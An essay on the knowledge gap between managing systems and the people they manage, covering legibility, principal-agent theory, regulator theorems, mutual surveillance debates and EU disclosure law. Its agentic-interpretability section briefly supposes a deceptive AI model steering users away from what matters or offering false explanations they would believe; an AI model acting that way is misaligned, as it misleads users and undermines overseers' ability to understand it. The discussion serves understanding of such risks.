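# Information asymmetry between a managing system and the people it manages, and whether the gap can be closed

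## What the knowledge gap is and why managing people produces it

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists have mostly studied it between buyers and sellers, insurers and customers, and employers and employees. It also arises wherever someone or something manages people: a tax office that assesses households, a ride-hailing company that decides which driver sees which trip and at what pay, or, in the future, an advanced AI system that allocates work across an economy. The managing side is the system, human or artificial, that allocates, directs or steers people's options. The managed side is the people whose options it sets, individually or as a group.

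The knowledge gap is the difference between how well the managing side can predict the managed side and how well the managed side can predict the managing side. If a company correctly predicts nine in ten of a worker's choices, and the worker correctly predicts six in ten of the company's, the gap is three in ten. This figure is only a rough guide, because the two sides are predicting different things that have no common scale, but it is usually clear which side predicts better.

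People who want to narrow the gap disagree about how. Some would make both sides visible to each other. Others would legally require the managing side to disclose how it decides. A third group would have outsiders check the managing side's claims without anyone having to understand the whole system. A fourth doubts that the managed side can keep up at all. Much of the disagreement is about insight, meaning knowledge of the system good enough to predict what it will do in new cases.

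The gap has three parts, and each needs its own remedy. The first and plainest is data. A ride-hailing company has a record of every offer and refusal across its fleet, while a driver remembers only her own. The company could close this part of the gap by handing over the records. The second part is the models built from the data. Even with identical records, a party that has paid a team to turn them into forecasts can predict much more than one with a spreadsheet. The company could release its model, or someone could pay for a rival one on the drivers' behalf.

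No amount of disclosure removes a difference in reasoning power, or capability asymmetry. Two chess players see the same board and know the same rules, but the stronger one still usually wins. If the asymmetry between the system and the people it manages grew very large, people would need helpers about as capable as the system, or arrangements that protect them whether or not they can follow its reasoning.

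NTIA's *Information Flow*, a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, points out that people may not know an AI system is being used on them, which can keep them from exercising rights they already have. The chapter also finds gaps on the managing side. An employer who buys a hiring system may not know whether the people in its training data resemble the employer's applicants.

### How the centre learns to read people

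For most of history, the information gap favored subjects over their rulers. The political scientist James C. Scott writes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials of the premodern state knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings or even identity. He argues that much of state-building was an effort to make subjects legible to the state. Something is legible to a reader who can understand it with little work.

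Scott's best small example is the road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut, which he describes in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), an essay he wrote after the book. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. These names are clear to locals but not to an ambulance dispatcher, so the state's maps call the road Route 77.

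Surnames have a similar history. People had them roughly in proportion to how much contact they had with officials. When Florence tried to register its population in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside.

Scott compares these simplifications to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. A state with the power to act on such a map also changes what the map depicts. France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows so that assessors didn't have to go inside to measure. Peasants then built houses with fewer openings, and Scott reports that the harm to rural health lasted more than a century. German foresters counted timber and then replanted the forest in even rows of a single species, partly because that made it easier to count. The new forest was profitable for nearly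 a century before the soil was exhausted. A managing side can thus end up with an accurate picture partly because it has changed the world to make it easier to measure.

The blogger David MacIver points out in *Legibility as a relationship* that legibility is always legibility to someone. No village's weights and measures were harder to understand than any other's, but a government dealing with thousands of villages had to translate thousands of times. The government also had the power to make merchants adopt its own units. This power determined who became legible to whom, because merchants had every reason to conform to the government and it had hardly any reason to conform to them.

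A reform can make a system clearer to officials while making it more confusing to the people they manage. Freehold land title did this in the colonies. "What was simplifying to an official was mystifying to most cultivators," Scott writes. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks and interpreters who had learned the French paperwork early sometimes became landlords to whole villages, whose cultivators had thought they were clearing free common land. Because the cultivators could not read the rules, this could happen even if the French hid nothing. A right to see the title register would have helped them little without someone to explain it.

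### What the people on the spot know

The people being managed have knowledge of their own. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the most neglected kind of knowledge is that of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who fills half-empty tramp steamers and a person who knows of an idle machine. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central planner as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

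People can also use local knowledge to resist those who manage them. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow the written rules exactly and production nearly stops because, as Scott observes, it depends on improvisations that no rulebook contains. Around 1500, the street plan of Bruges was easy for residents to follow but baffling to strangers, and Scott considers this kind of illegibility a reliable resource for political autonomy.

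Hayek's argument was about aggregates, so it applies only partly to a company that logs each driver's position and each refusal. Because the company keeps individual records, the centre now receives some, but not all, of what the "man on the spot" used to know. The log records that a driver turned down a trip to the airport, for example, but not that her brakes felt soft.

Individual pricing may be the bigger change. In Hayek's market, people who use tin need not know why it has become scarce, because its price leads them to economise. This works because they all face the same price. When a company sets a separate price for each person, an offer reflects the company's view of both the trip and the person, who cannot tell how much each affected the price.

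### When the principal knows more than the agent

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies contracts between one party (the principal) and another (the agent) whose knowledge or behaviour the principal cannot fully observe. In the usual version, the agent knows more. A worker knows the lowest pay she would accept, and a driver buying insurance knows how he drives. Because the principal cannot tell an agent who would accept less from one who would hold out for more, it has to offer terms that the second would accept. The first agent keeps the difference, which economists call an information rent.

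*Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) reverses the arrangement. Two features of a customer determine the risk. The customer privately knows one of them, and the insurer privately knows how that one correlates with the other. In an example that is not from the paper, a customer might know that she often drives at night, while only the insurer knows what night driving implies about her claims.

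Finely tuned contracts sort customers better, but a clever customer can work out the correlation from the menu. The insurer's best policy is to pool on a single statistical model that makes the customer's private information worthless over part of the range, and to disclose everything elsewhere. An earlier version by Brunnermeier and colleagues (2023) adds that customers who draw every valid inference from what they see limit how much the insurer can gain. This limit depends on customers' reasoning power, which is one part of the gap. Real customers presumably infer much less, so the limit on the insurer is weaker.

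Economists had considered principals with private information before *Inverse Selection*, which cites Roger Myerson's 1983 paper on the subject. But Brunnermeier and colleagues note that in standard insurance models, still only the customer has private information. Large datasets and machine learning make it common for the insurer to have it instead.

### Why steering calls for a model

So far this explains why the managing side can build good models of people, but there is also an argument that it must. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), and people have relied on that title ever since.

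In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system produces events S, a regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The less the outcomes vary, the more successful the regulator is. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by the entropy H(Z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become harder to predict.

All of the best possible regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower entropy by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, so it would not be the best possible. (With only two outcomes, going from 50/50 to 60/40 lowers entropy from 1 bit to about 0.97.) The regulator therefore loses nothing by keeping one response per event and dropping the rest, which leaves a mapping h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call a regulator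 with such a mapping a model of the system.

They admitted that regulators that aren't models could do just as well, but called them unnecessarily complex. The word "model" is a more serious problem. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball drops into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest perfect regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, forever. This maps every hole location to the same angle, so the regulator counts as a model of the hole's location under the theorem, even though it contains no information about where the hole is. Thobani also notes that a regulator can minimise entropy by always producing the same bad outcome.

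In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that the 1970 paper does not prove the claim in its title, and they offer a replacement theorem. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of good states, an observer can consistently attribute to it beliefs about that environment, which it updates as inputs arrive. Because this result needs few assumptions, the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer who attributes them. The good regulator theorem is therefore weak support for the claim that managers must understand the people they manage.

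A result from Google DeepMind is a good deal stronger. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps such as "reach A, then B, then C". For every such goal it succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and fixed probabilities P govern what each action leads to. The theorem is that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of every one of those probabilities, with an error of at most

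√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an even-odds transition and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle 50-step goals and at most about 0.03 when it can handle 500-step goals. "World model" here means this table of estimated probabilities. The term also covers video generators and learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes how many meanings it has.

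The method of extraction shows why the result holds. An observer can use a dispatch system's choices to infer how often a certain driver accepts a certain offer, without looking inside the system. The observer gives the system a goal it can meet in either of two ways: make the offer 100 times and get at most k acceptances, or make it 100 times and get more than k. The system's first move commits it to one of these, and a competent system chooses the likelier. The observer then raises k step by step until the choice flips. If it flips at 70, the system's behaviour encodes an acceptance rate of about 70 percent.

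Richens and colleagues tested a version of this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n, even though their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. The original proof required an agent that never randomises and sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both conditions, but the reconstruction is less precise for agents that randomise.

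Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at the very next step need not have any world model. This exception hardly applies to managers, who have to keep a workforce on the road through the evening and bring it back the next week. A more serious worry is that the theorem assumes an environment with fixed probabilities, while people learn and react to the manager. Strictly, the theorem covers a simpler world than any real workplace, though it is hard to see why a manager would need to know less about a workforce that is less predictable.

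Neither theorem requires the controlled party to model the controller. Conant and Ashby call the regulated system the regulator's "opponent", but it only emits events with given frequencies. In the DeepMind result, the environment is a table of probabilities with no goals. The need for a model falls on whoever is doing the steering. The definitions of Virgo and colleagues make this clear because they are nearly symmetrical, and the agent is whichever party an observer treats as having the goal. A driver who takes whatever trips come can manage without a model of the company, but she needs one if she wants to steer her own pay. It is hard for her to get, because the extraction method works only for someone who can set the system's goals, and drivers cannot.

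### One trip, two kinds of driver

Suppose a trip is worth 14 to a platform, and the lowest pay a driver will accept for it is either 6 or 9, with equal odds. The driver knows which, but the platform doesn't. If it offers 9, every driver accepts and the platform earns 5. If it offers 6, only half of them accept, so it earns 8 half the time, an average of 4. The platform therefore offers 9, and a driver who would have accepted 6 keeps a surplus of 3, called her information rent.

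Now let the platform predict each driver's minimum perfectly. It offers 6 to one kind and 9 to the other, earns 8 or 5, and averages 6.5. The surplus of 3 has gone. The same trips take place as before, so prediction has created nothing here and has only moved money. (It would be different for a trip worth less than 12. There an ignorant platform prefers to offer 6 and lose the costlier drivers, so prediction adds trips and takes nothing from anyone.)

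An imperfect prediction can also raise the platform's earnings. If it is right with probability q for both kinds of driver, offering 6 to drivers it marks as low-cost earns an average of 8q, which is more than the safe 5 when q is above 62.5 percent. At 80 percent accuracy, the platform averages 5.7 and the low-cost driver's expected surplus falls to 0.6. One in five high-cost drivers gets an offer of 6 and turns it down, so some worthwhile trips do not happen.

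To win her 3 back, the low-cost driver would first need data showing that the trip is worth 14 and that other drivers are offered 9 for it. Without those figures, an offer of 6 just looks like a poor trip. She could use them to work out how much there is to argue over, but they wouldn't raise her offer by themselves.

With insight, she would know how the platform responds to a refusal. If the platform bases its forecasts on behaviour, she can turn down 6 until she looks like a high-cost driver and then collect 9. In the model she loses nothing by refusing, because 6 was already the least she would take. In practice, a week of refusals could leave her short of rent money. The plan also fails if the platform bases its forecasts on things she cannot fake, such as her car or her postcode, or if it passes the trip to someone else at 6.

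At that point she needs leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it. One driver's refusal costs the platform 8 only if nobody else will take the trip for 6. If all the low-cost drivers refused anything under 9, the platform would be back to earning 5 or nothing, and it would pay 9 however well it could predict them. All the drivers together could hold out for 12 and still leave it 2, though they would need to know the figure of 14 to tell that the platform could pay 12 but not 15. In the example, a pact never to drive for less than 9 works even if no one in it knows how the forecasts are made. Understanding the forecasts completely may still leave a driver working for 6 if nobody will refuse alongside her. Field studies would have to show whether real drivers manage anything like this pact.

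## The case for making both sides visible to each other

In the trip example, a driver who could see the company's records as easily as the company sees hers would know from the start that the trip was worth 14. Reciprocal transparency means that people can watch those who watch them, by the same means. Its supporters mostly expect the managing side to keep collecting information about people, and they want the managed side to have the same tools.

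### Inspecting the inspector

An early case for making both sides visible to each other comes from Jeremy Bentham, who also popularised the best-known design for one-sided watching. His *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a series of letters from 1787, describes a circular prison with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Light from outside makes every prisoner visible, while blinds and partitions in the lodge stop the prisoners from seeing whether anyone is there. Bentham thought a building 100 feet across could reasonably have six floors of 48 cells each, enough for 288 people.

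Bentham also wanted somebody to watch the inspector, so he proposed opening the prison to the public, which he called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". He didn't mind why people came, because a woman visiting her jailed brother and a man with a free afternoon would both be witnesses if the inspector abused his post.

Bentham's best argument is that his round prison would take less effort to inspect. In an ordinary prison with nine hundred cells, a visiting magistrate has to open them one at a time, and meanwhile the staff can tidy the worst of the others and coach the people inside. In the round prison he sees everything at once from the lodge. Bentham reckoned that a visitor could inspect all of Newgate, a London prison, in a quarter of an hour if it followed his plan. The building lets the inspector see the prisoners, and anyone who stands where he stands gets the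 same view. Similarly, a ride-hailing company can use its log of offers and refusals to see how drivers behave, and an outsider could use the same log to see how the company treats them.

The chance that a stranger may walk in deters the inspector from misbehaving. This requires little good faith from him, but a good deal from whoever controls the door. Bentham allowed for closing it for "very special reasons", and a footnote adds that the prison might keep visitors behind a rail and forbid them to talk to the prisoners. Under those rules, a visitor could see that a prisoner was thin but couldn't ask him why. She also wouldn't learn how the inspector decides whom to punish, so she would gain a check on his visible conduct but little insight.

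### Two cities with the same cameras

The science-fiction writer David Brin proposes giving everyone the same view as the people who watch them. He published the idea as a *Wired* article in 1996 and as a book, *The Transparent Society*, in 1998. In the book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, he imagines two cities with a camera on every lamppost. In one, the pictures go to police headquarters. In the other, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch. A woman out late checks what is around the next corner, and an officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows that strangers are watching. People can also see inside police headquarters, including the room where officers monitor the cameras.

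Brin doesn't offer a third city without cameras because he thinks nobody can have one. Britain already had more than 300,000 cameras when he wrote, they were getting smaller and cheaper, and he expected the rich and the police to have them whatever the law said. He quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's warning that privacy laws only "make the bugs smaller". If that is right, a ban on watching mostly stops the weak from doing it, and the remaining question is who else gets to watch. The case for watching back is strongest here because it holds even if surveillance is bad, as long as it is unavoidable.

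He also thinks that mutual visibility makes people restrain themselves. Diners in a restaurant could stare at one another but mostly don't, partly because somebody might notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole in one and stare unnoticed for as long as he liked. The analogy suits people of roughly equal standing. It fits a pricing algorithm less well, because the algorithm can't feel embarrassed at being caught, so any embarrassment would have to reach the people who run it.

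Brin also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who blames wars, lawsuits and failed negotiations on one side not knowing what the other knows. Hanson says that with symmetric information, people could negotiate changes that left everyone feeling better off. This is half right in the trip example. If the driver and the company both knew all the figures, they would never miss a worthwhile deal, but they would still have to settle who gets the gain. Hanson also lists as a problem that a monopolist can't charge each person exactly what a thing is worth to them, but the low-cost driver gained 3 because the company lacked that kind of information.

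Brin doesn't count on leaders' goodwill, because he expects them to hate criticism. But his second city, where citizens can watch police headquarters on camera, still needs somebody to connect the cameras to the network and leave them connected. Even with hundreds of feeds, a citizen can't tell whether another room has no camera. The group blog Boing Boing (2008) objected that nobody can be sure the powerful are disclosing everything, and pointed to a secret high-security tax-filing system that Britain kept for the very rich.

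### Carrying your own camera

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who builds wearable computers, has an approach that does not require asking for access. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) takes its title from the French for "below" and "to watch", and uses the word for people observing organisations with equipment they carry themselves. Its best-known example is the video that George Holliday, a Los Angeles resident, took of police officers beating Rodney King after a traffic stop. The video led to a serious debate about police brutality and to a trial of the officers, which ended without convictions.

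Sousveillance, in which the people being watched make their own recordings, gives the weaker side evidence. A shop owns its surveillance footage and decides what to keep and what to show. Mann (2016), in *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, writes that surveillance often captures only a partial truth. Someone with her own recording can build a case from material she controls. Equiveillance is a balance between surveillance and sousveillance in which people can routinely do this.

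In 2001 Mann and his students tried out sousveillance in the streets and shops of a large Canadian city. Passers-by rarely minded when a wearable projector threw their own pictures onto the pavement. Staff in shops often objected to a head-mounted camera that flashed every 19 seconds, and more so in places with many surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellery stores. The objections tended to fade if the wearer explained that he couldn't control the camera or take it off, or if he complained loudly into a headset, to an imaginary boss, that people there didn't seem to like having their pictures taken. This fits what Mann and colleagues expected, that the watchers mind the challenge to their authority more than the pictures. But these were art performances, not controlled trials, and other explanations are possible, such as guards feeling sorry for the wearer.

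The performers also asked shop staff about the dark ceiling domes, a type that often hides cameras. Staff in one shop said the domes were temperature sensors, and the owner of a record store said his were light fixtures. They may have been lying or may not have known. Customers could hardly rely on such answers, so they had good reason to bring their own equipment.

Of these proposals, Mann's requires the least honesty from the managing side, but recording must be permitted or at least tolerated. Mann coined the word "McVeillance" for watching people while forbidding them to watch back. According to the University of Toronto's *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial*, he co-sponsored a proposed New York State law that would give personal recording the same legal standing as surveillance.

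Even with that right, people can film a beating more easily than they can record a pricing rule. A driver can save a screenshot of every offer she gets, and if thousands of drivers pooled their screenshots, they could narrow the part of the knowledge gap that comes from data. The screenshots wouldn't contain the model that set the prices, although someone might be able to estimate it from enough of them.

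### When one side can do more with what it learns

The best-known objection comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that mutual disclosure keeps a balance of power only where one already exists. Suppose a police officer stops you and asks for identification. With your name, the officer can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. You can ask for the officer's name in return, but you can do little with it.

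Schneier compares a person's existing power to an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. The comparison is loose, but made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose x units of information are worth x^p to someone with power p, and that a citizen has p = 1 and a police force has p = 3. If each learns 2 units about the other, the information is worth 2 to the citizen and 8 to the police. If both then disclose twice as much, it is worth 4 to the citizen and 64 to the police, so the difference grows from 6 to 60 even though both sides disclosed equally.

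He concludes that openness should be required of the government but not of ordinary people. Cameras trained on the police and public access to government records reduce the difference in power, while forced openness for ordinary people increases it. In his example, New York police arrested a seventeen-year-old in 2005 over a shooting, and the suspect secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had ever questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the suspect seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. The case is an example of Mann's mechanism, though it depended on a legal system that was willing to act on the recording.

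*In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin's reply from the same year, largely accepts the exponent but says that people can raise their own. They can pool their influence by joining campaigning organisations, and set powerful groups against each other, such as unions against management or regulators against tycoons. With the made-up numbers, citizens who raised their exponent to p = 3 by organising would get the same 64 from the disclosure as the police. Brin also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to need watching. He expects elites to write the definitions and exploit every exception, and he challenges readers to name one time when elites let themselves be blinded.

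Schneier and Brin both want government to be more transparent, and they roughly agree that information is worth more to people who have more power. They disagree about whether the difference in power stays fixed as information flows. Schneier treats it as fixed at the moment of disclosure, which seems right for someone stopped at the roadside by a police officer. Brin is thinking in decades, which gives people time to organise. How much drivers would gain from mutual visibility therefore depends on whether they have an organisation that can use what it learns.

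They also disagree about whether anyone can stop the strong from looking, and I think Brin overstates his case. The secret ballot is a decent answer to his challenge. Governments could easily record how each citizen votes, but they have set up booths and unmarked papers to prevent themselves from doing so. Such cases are probably rare, though, and Schneier's one-way policy would require many of them.

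Brin is also too confident about what watching the government achieves. He writes that when police arrest citizens for recording them, judges throw out the arrests every time. But even a lawful recording may change little. In 2014 a bystander filmed a New York police officer choking Eric Garner, who died, and a grand jury declined to indict the officer. On *David Brin's transparency page*, Brin asks whether what government knows about people matters more than what it might do to them. He seems to think the second matters more. If so, seeing what the government does helps people only to the extent that they can act on what they see.

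### A system that explains itself

Watching conduct is less useful with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, because people can read its answers and still have little idea what it will do next. In June 2025, a group at Google DeepMind proposed getting the model to help people understand it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study a model's internal parts.

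Agentic interpretability has three components. The model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without being asked. The explanation continues over many turns of conversation. The model also tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to choose what to explain next, so that the user can understand the model better. Kim and colleagues argue that without this information, the model would have to guess what the user needed and could succeed only by luck or by explaining at great length. They imagine a chess tutor that notices a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets puzzles to match.

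Bentham, Brin and Mann all try to offset what the managing side knows about people. This proposal uses that knowledge as part of the remedy, because a system that predicts its user well can teach her well. That is its main attraction but also its main danger, since a system that can predict which explanation a driver will understand may also be able to predict which false one she will believe. Kim and colleagues warn that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

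They acknowledge that the method depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could steer the conversation away from whatever mattered, so they think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They saw 2025 as a window of opportunity, because most advanced models did not then consistently show severe, overt deception. Even a cooperative, honest model can give a wrong account of itself, because models know little about why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can produce good sentences without being able to teach the rules of grammar.

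Kim and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while switching off some of its internal connections or amplifying some of its activity, and ask it to explain what changed. A lying model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it didn't control. This seems promising for a laboratory or an outside auditor with access to the model's internals, but a driver can only talk to the model.

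A private conversation also leaves people with nothing they can examine together. Inspective methods often produce an artefact, such as a list of influential training examples, that everyone can look at and debate. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end of each conversation. That would help, but ten thousand drivers, each with a personalised summary, would still struggle to work out whether the system had told them all the same thing.

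### Learning the machine's concepts

Been Kim, the proposal's first author, had argued earlier that people can't understand machines using only the concepts they already have. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) draws two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what machines know. She puts move 37 in the part of M that lies outside H. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made that move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. She compares the problem to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment that grows slowly and is somewhere between liking and love. A foreigner has to learn a good deal about Korea to understand the word properly.

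Kim thinks her field spent years pretending that what machines know (M) and what humans know (H) were the same. One result was a family of popular explanation methods that gave nearly identical outputs for a trained network and for one with randomised weights. She wants people to expand H instead.

Kim's evidence that this can work comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. She and her collaborators searched its internals for concepts that distinguished the lines it chose from those it rejected. They discarded the 96 percent they couldn't teach to another AI. Then they showed grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, AlphaZero gives up its queen for less valuable pieces and long-term control of the board. Kim reports that grandmasters who trained on that concept improved by 50 percent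 on positions they hadn't seen.

The method required willing researchers with access to AlphaZero's internals, and exceptionally skilled pupils. It did not require good faith from AlphaZero, which had no stake in what the grandmasters believed. The grandmasters are so good that their coaches may spend weeks, months or even years teaching them one new thing, and there were still concepts that none of them learned. Few drivers could put that much work into understanding a dispatch system.

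An audience member asked whether the leftover concepts might matter for safety. Kim replied that M and H will never coincide, that some of M may be impossible for human intelligence to grasp, and that people will have to choose which parts to learn. The people being managed would have to make that choice without knowing what the other parts contained.

### A mandate the user can withdraw

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) proposes relying more on limits than on understanding for AI assistants that stay with a person all day and follow her work, messages and health. Such an agent would probably know far more about its user than she knows about it. Ferreira would let it perceive and adapt to her only within bounds she has authorised. It must treat its picture of her condition as an uncertain estimate, open to correction, and record what it did, including when it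 deliberately held back. The user gives the agent a standing mandate, which she can revoke, and through it she bears responsibility for what the agent does.

The paper is purely theoretical. Its proposal mainly gives the user control, since she can dismiss an agent even if she doesn't understand it at all. This suits an assistant that works for the person it watches. But a dispatch system watches the driver and works for the company, so the driver has no authority to dismiss it.

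Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership, because a vendor may run an agent on a customer's behalf. A customer who holds the mandate can revoke it, which ends the agent's authority to act for her, but only the vendor, as owner, can shut the agent down. She then depends on the vendor's good faith to stop an agent that already knows her very well.

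## The case for a legal duty to disclose

Supporters of a disclosure duty want the law to require the managing side to reveal facts about how it decides, so that access to those facts doesn't depend on goodwill. Visitors to Bentham's prison could enter only if somebody opened the door, and a customer who dismisses an AI agent still depends on its vendor to shut it down.

Drivers have reason to expect little from voluntary disclosure. In the trip example, the platform earned more once it could predict each driver's minimum. If it told drivers that the trip was worth 14, it would give them a figure to bargain with and gain nothing in return. It might volunteer flattering facts, such as its average pay, but drivers would learn little from facts the platform picked.

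The law professor Frank Pasquale made this argument early on in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit scoring, internet search and finance. He writes that scrutinising others while avoiding scrutiny oneself is "one of the most important forms of power". According to Pasquale, a company can avoid scrutiny by locking its information away, by relying on laws and contracts that forbid insiders to talk, or by giving an investigator so many documents that she never finds the one she needs.

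Courts already interfere in a company's private affairs when they enforce legal secrecy by punishing people for leaking trade secrets, which weakens the common complaint that disclosure duties interfere in those affairs. A state that helps a company keep its methods secret can reasonably set conditions on that help. Pasquale favours "qualified transparency" over full publication, with some facts going only to people who can use them and will keep them confidential.

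### What the company reveals, and to whom

Disclosure duties differ in what the managing side has to reveal. The lightest duty is to reveal that a system is in use. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots in the EU have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious (law firm Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Heavier duties require disclosure of the main factors the system uses, the reasons for a particular decision, or the raw data. How useful each disclosure is depends on who receives it.

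| What the company reveals | What one driver can do with it | What an expert working for many drivers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a system is in use | Claim rights she already has | Decide which companies to look into |
| The main factors and their weight | Guess which of her habits affect her pay | Look for factors that the law forbids |
| The reasons for one decision | Correct a wrong fact, or appeal | Find similar cases with different outcomes |
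| Raw data | Check her own record | Estimate the pricing rule |

The driver knows things no one else does, such as why she refused the airport trip, but she has little time and sees only her own case. Her representatives can collect cases and hire an expert. A regulator can demand answers and look at trade secrets, but may have thousands of companies to supervise. An outside auditor may have the most skill, but has a reason to be lenient if the company pays the auditor and can choose another.

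Only some of these disclosures help people understand the system. Knowing that it exists doesn't let anyone predict what it will do, and the true reason for one decision may not apply to the next.

### A phone contract and a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

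People can hardly contest a decision they don't understand, so Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

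A mobile operator refused a contract to a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. It sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score was very good, so it could not explain the refusal. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice had already held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

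Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It still gave CK nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK had to sue again. If a company can withhold an explanation even after a final court ruling, few seem likely to offer one unprompted.

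The Viennese court hearing CK's second case asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. His list included her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

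The European judges, by contrast, recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, and held that the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from giving one. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is short and clear enough for the person concerned. She has to be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

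That kind of explanation is easy to understand but gives limited insight. Suppose an agency awards 2 points for each year at an address and 3 for each year in a job, and approves anyone with 12 points. An applicant with two years of each has 10, and the agency tells her that she needed one more year at her address. She now knows how to qualify, but not whether more time in her job would have helped, so she can't predict whether her neighbour will be approved.

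The neighbour has no years at his address and three in his job, which makes 9 points, and the agency tells him that he needed exactly one more year in the job. If the two compare answers and know that the agency adds up points, they can see that three years at an address plus two in a job get the same result as four in a job, so three years at an address must count for as much as two in a job. For a rule that adds up ten factors, about ten such answers would usually be enough to reconstruct the relative weights and the threshold. Explanations that are of little use to each person alone can therefore be very useful to a union that collects them. They can also be very useful to a competitor, which is why companies worry about secrecy.

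If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the person gets to see. Austrian law had generally denied people access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled that this blanket exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR.

The Viennese court had worried that a company could send CK a false explanation if she couldn't check it, and the ruling did not resolve this. The Court of Justice of the European Union required the agency to explain the difference between the good score it had shown her and the bad one the operator had apparently received, but did not make the expert's list of other people's scores a general requirement. In practice, she may need a regulator or a judge to check the explanation. The case was also slow for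 a dispute over a phone contract, with the European ruling coming more than five years after CK had won in Austria.

### What platforms must tell the people who work through them

Another weakness of Article 22 for workers is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can try to escape it by having a manager approve what the software recommends. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, covers decisions that automated systems either take or "support", including the pricing of individual jobs. Most of its rules on algorithms apply to self-employed drivers as well as employees. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes these rules as the EU's first algorithmic-transparency duties, although the GDPR already required some transparency about automated decisions.

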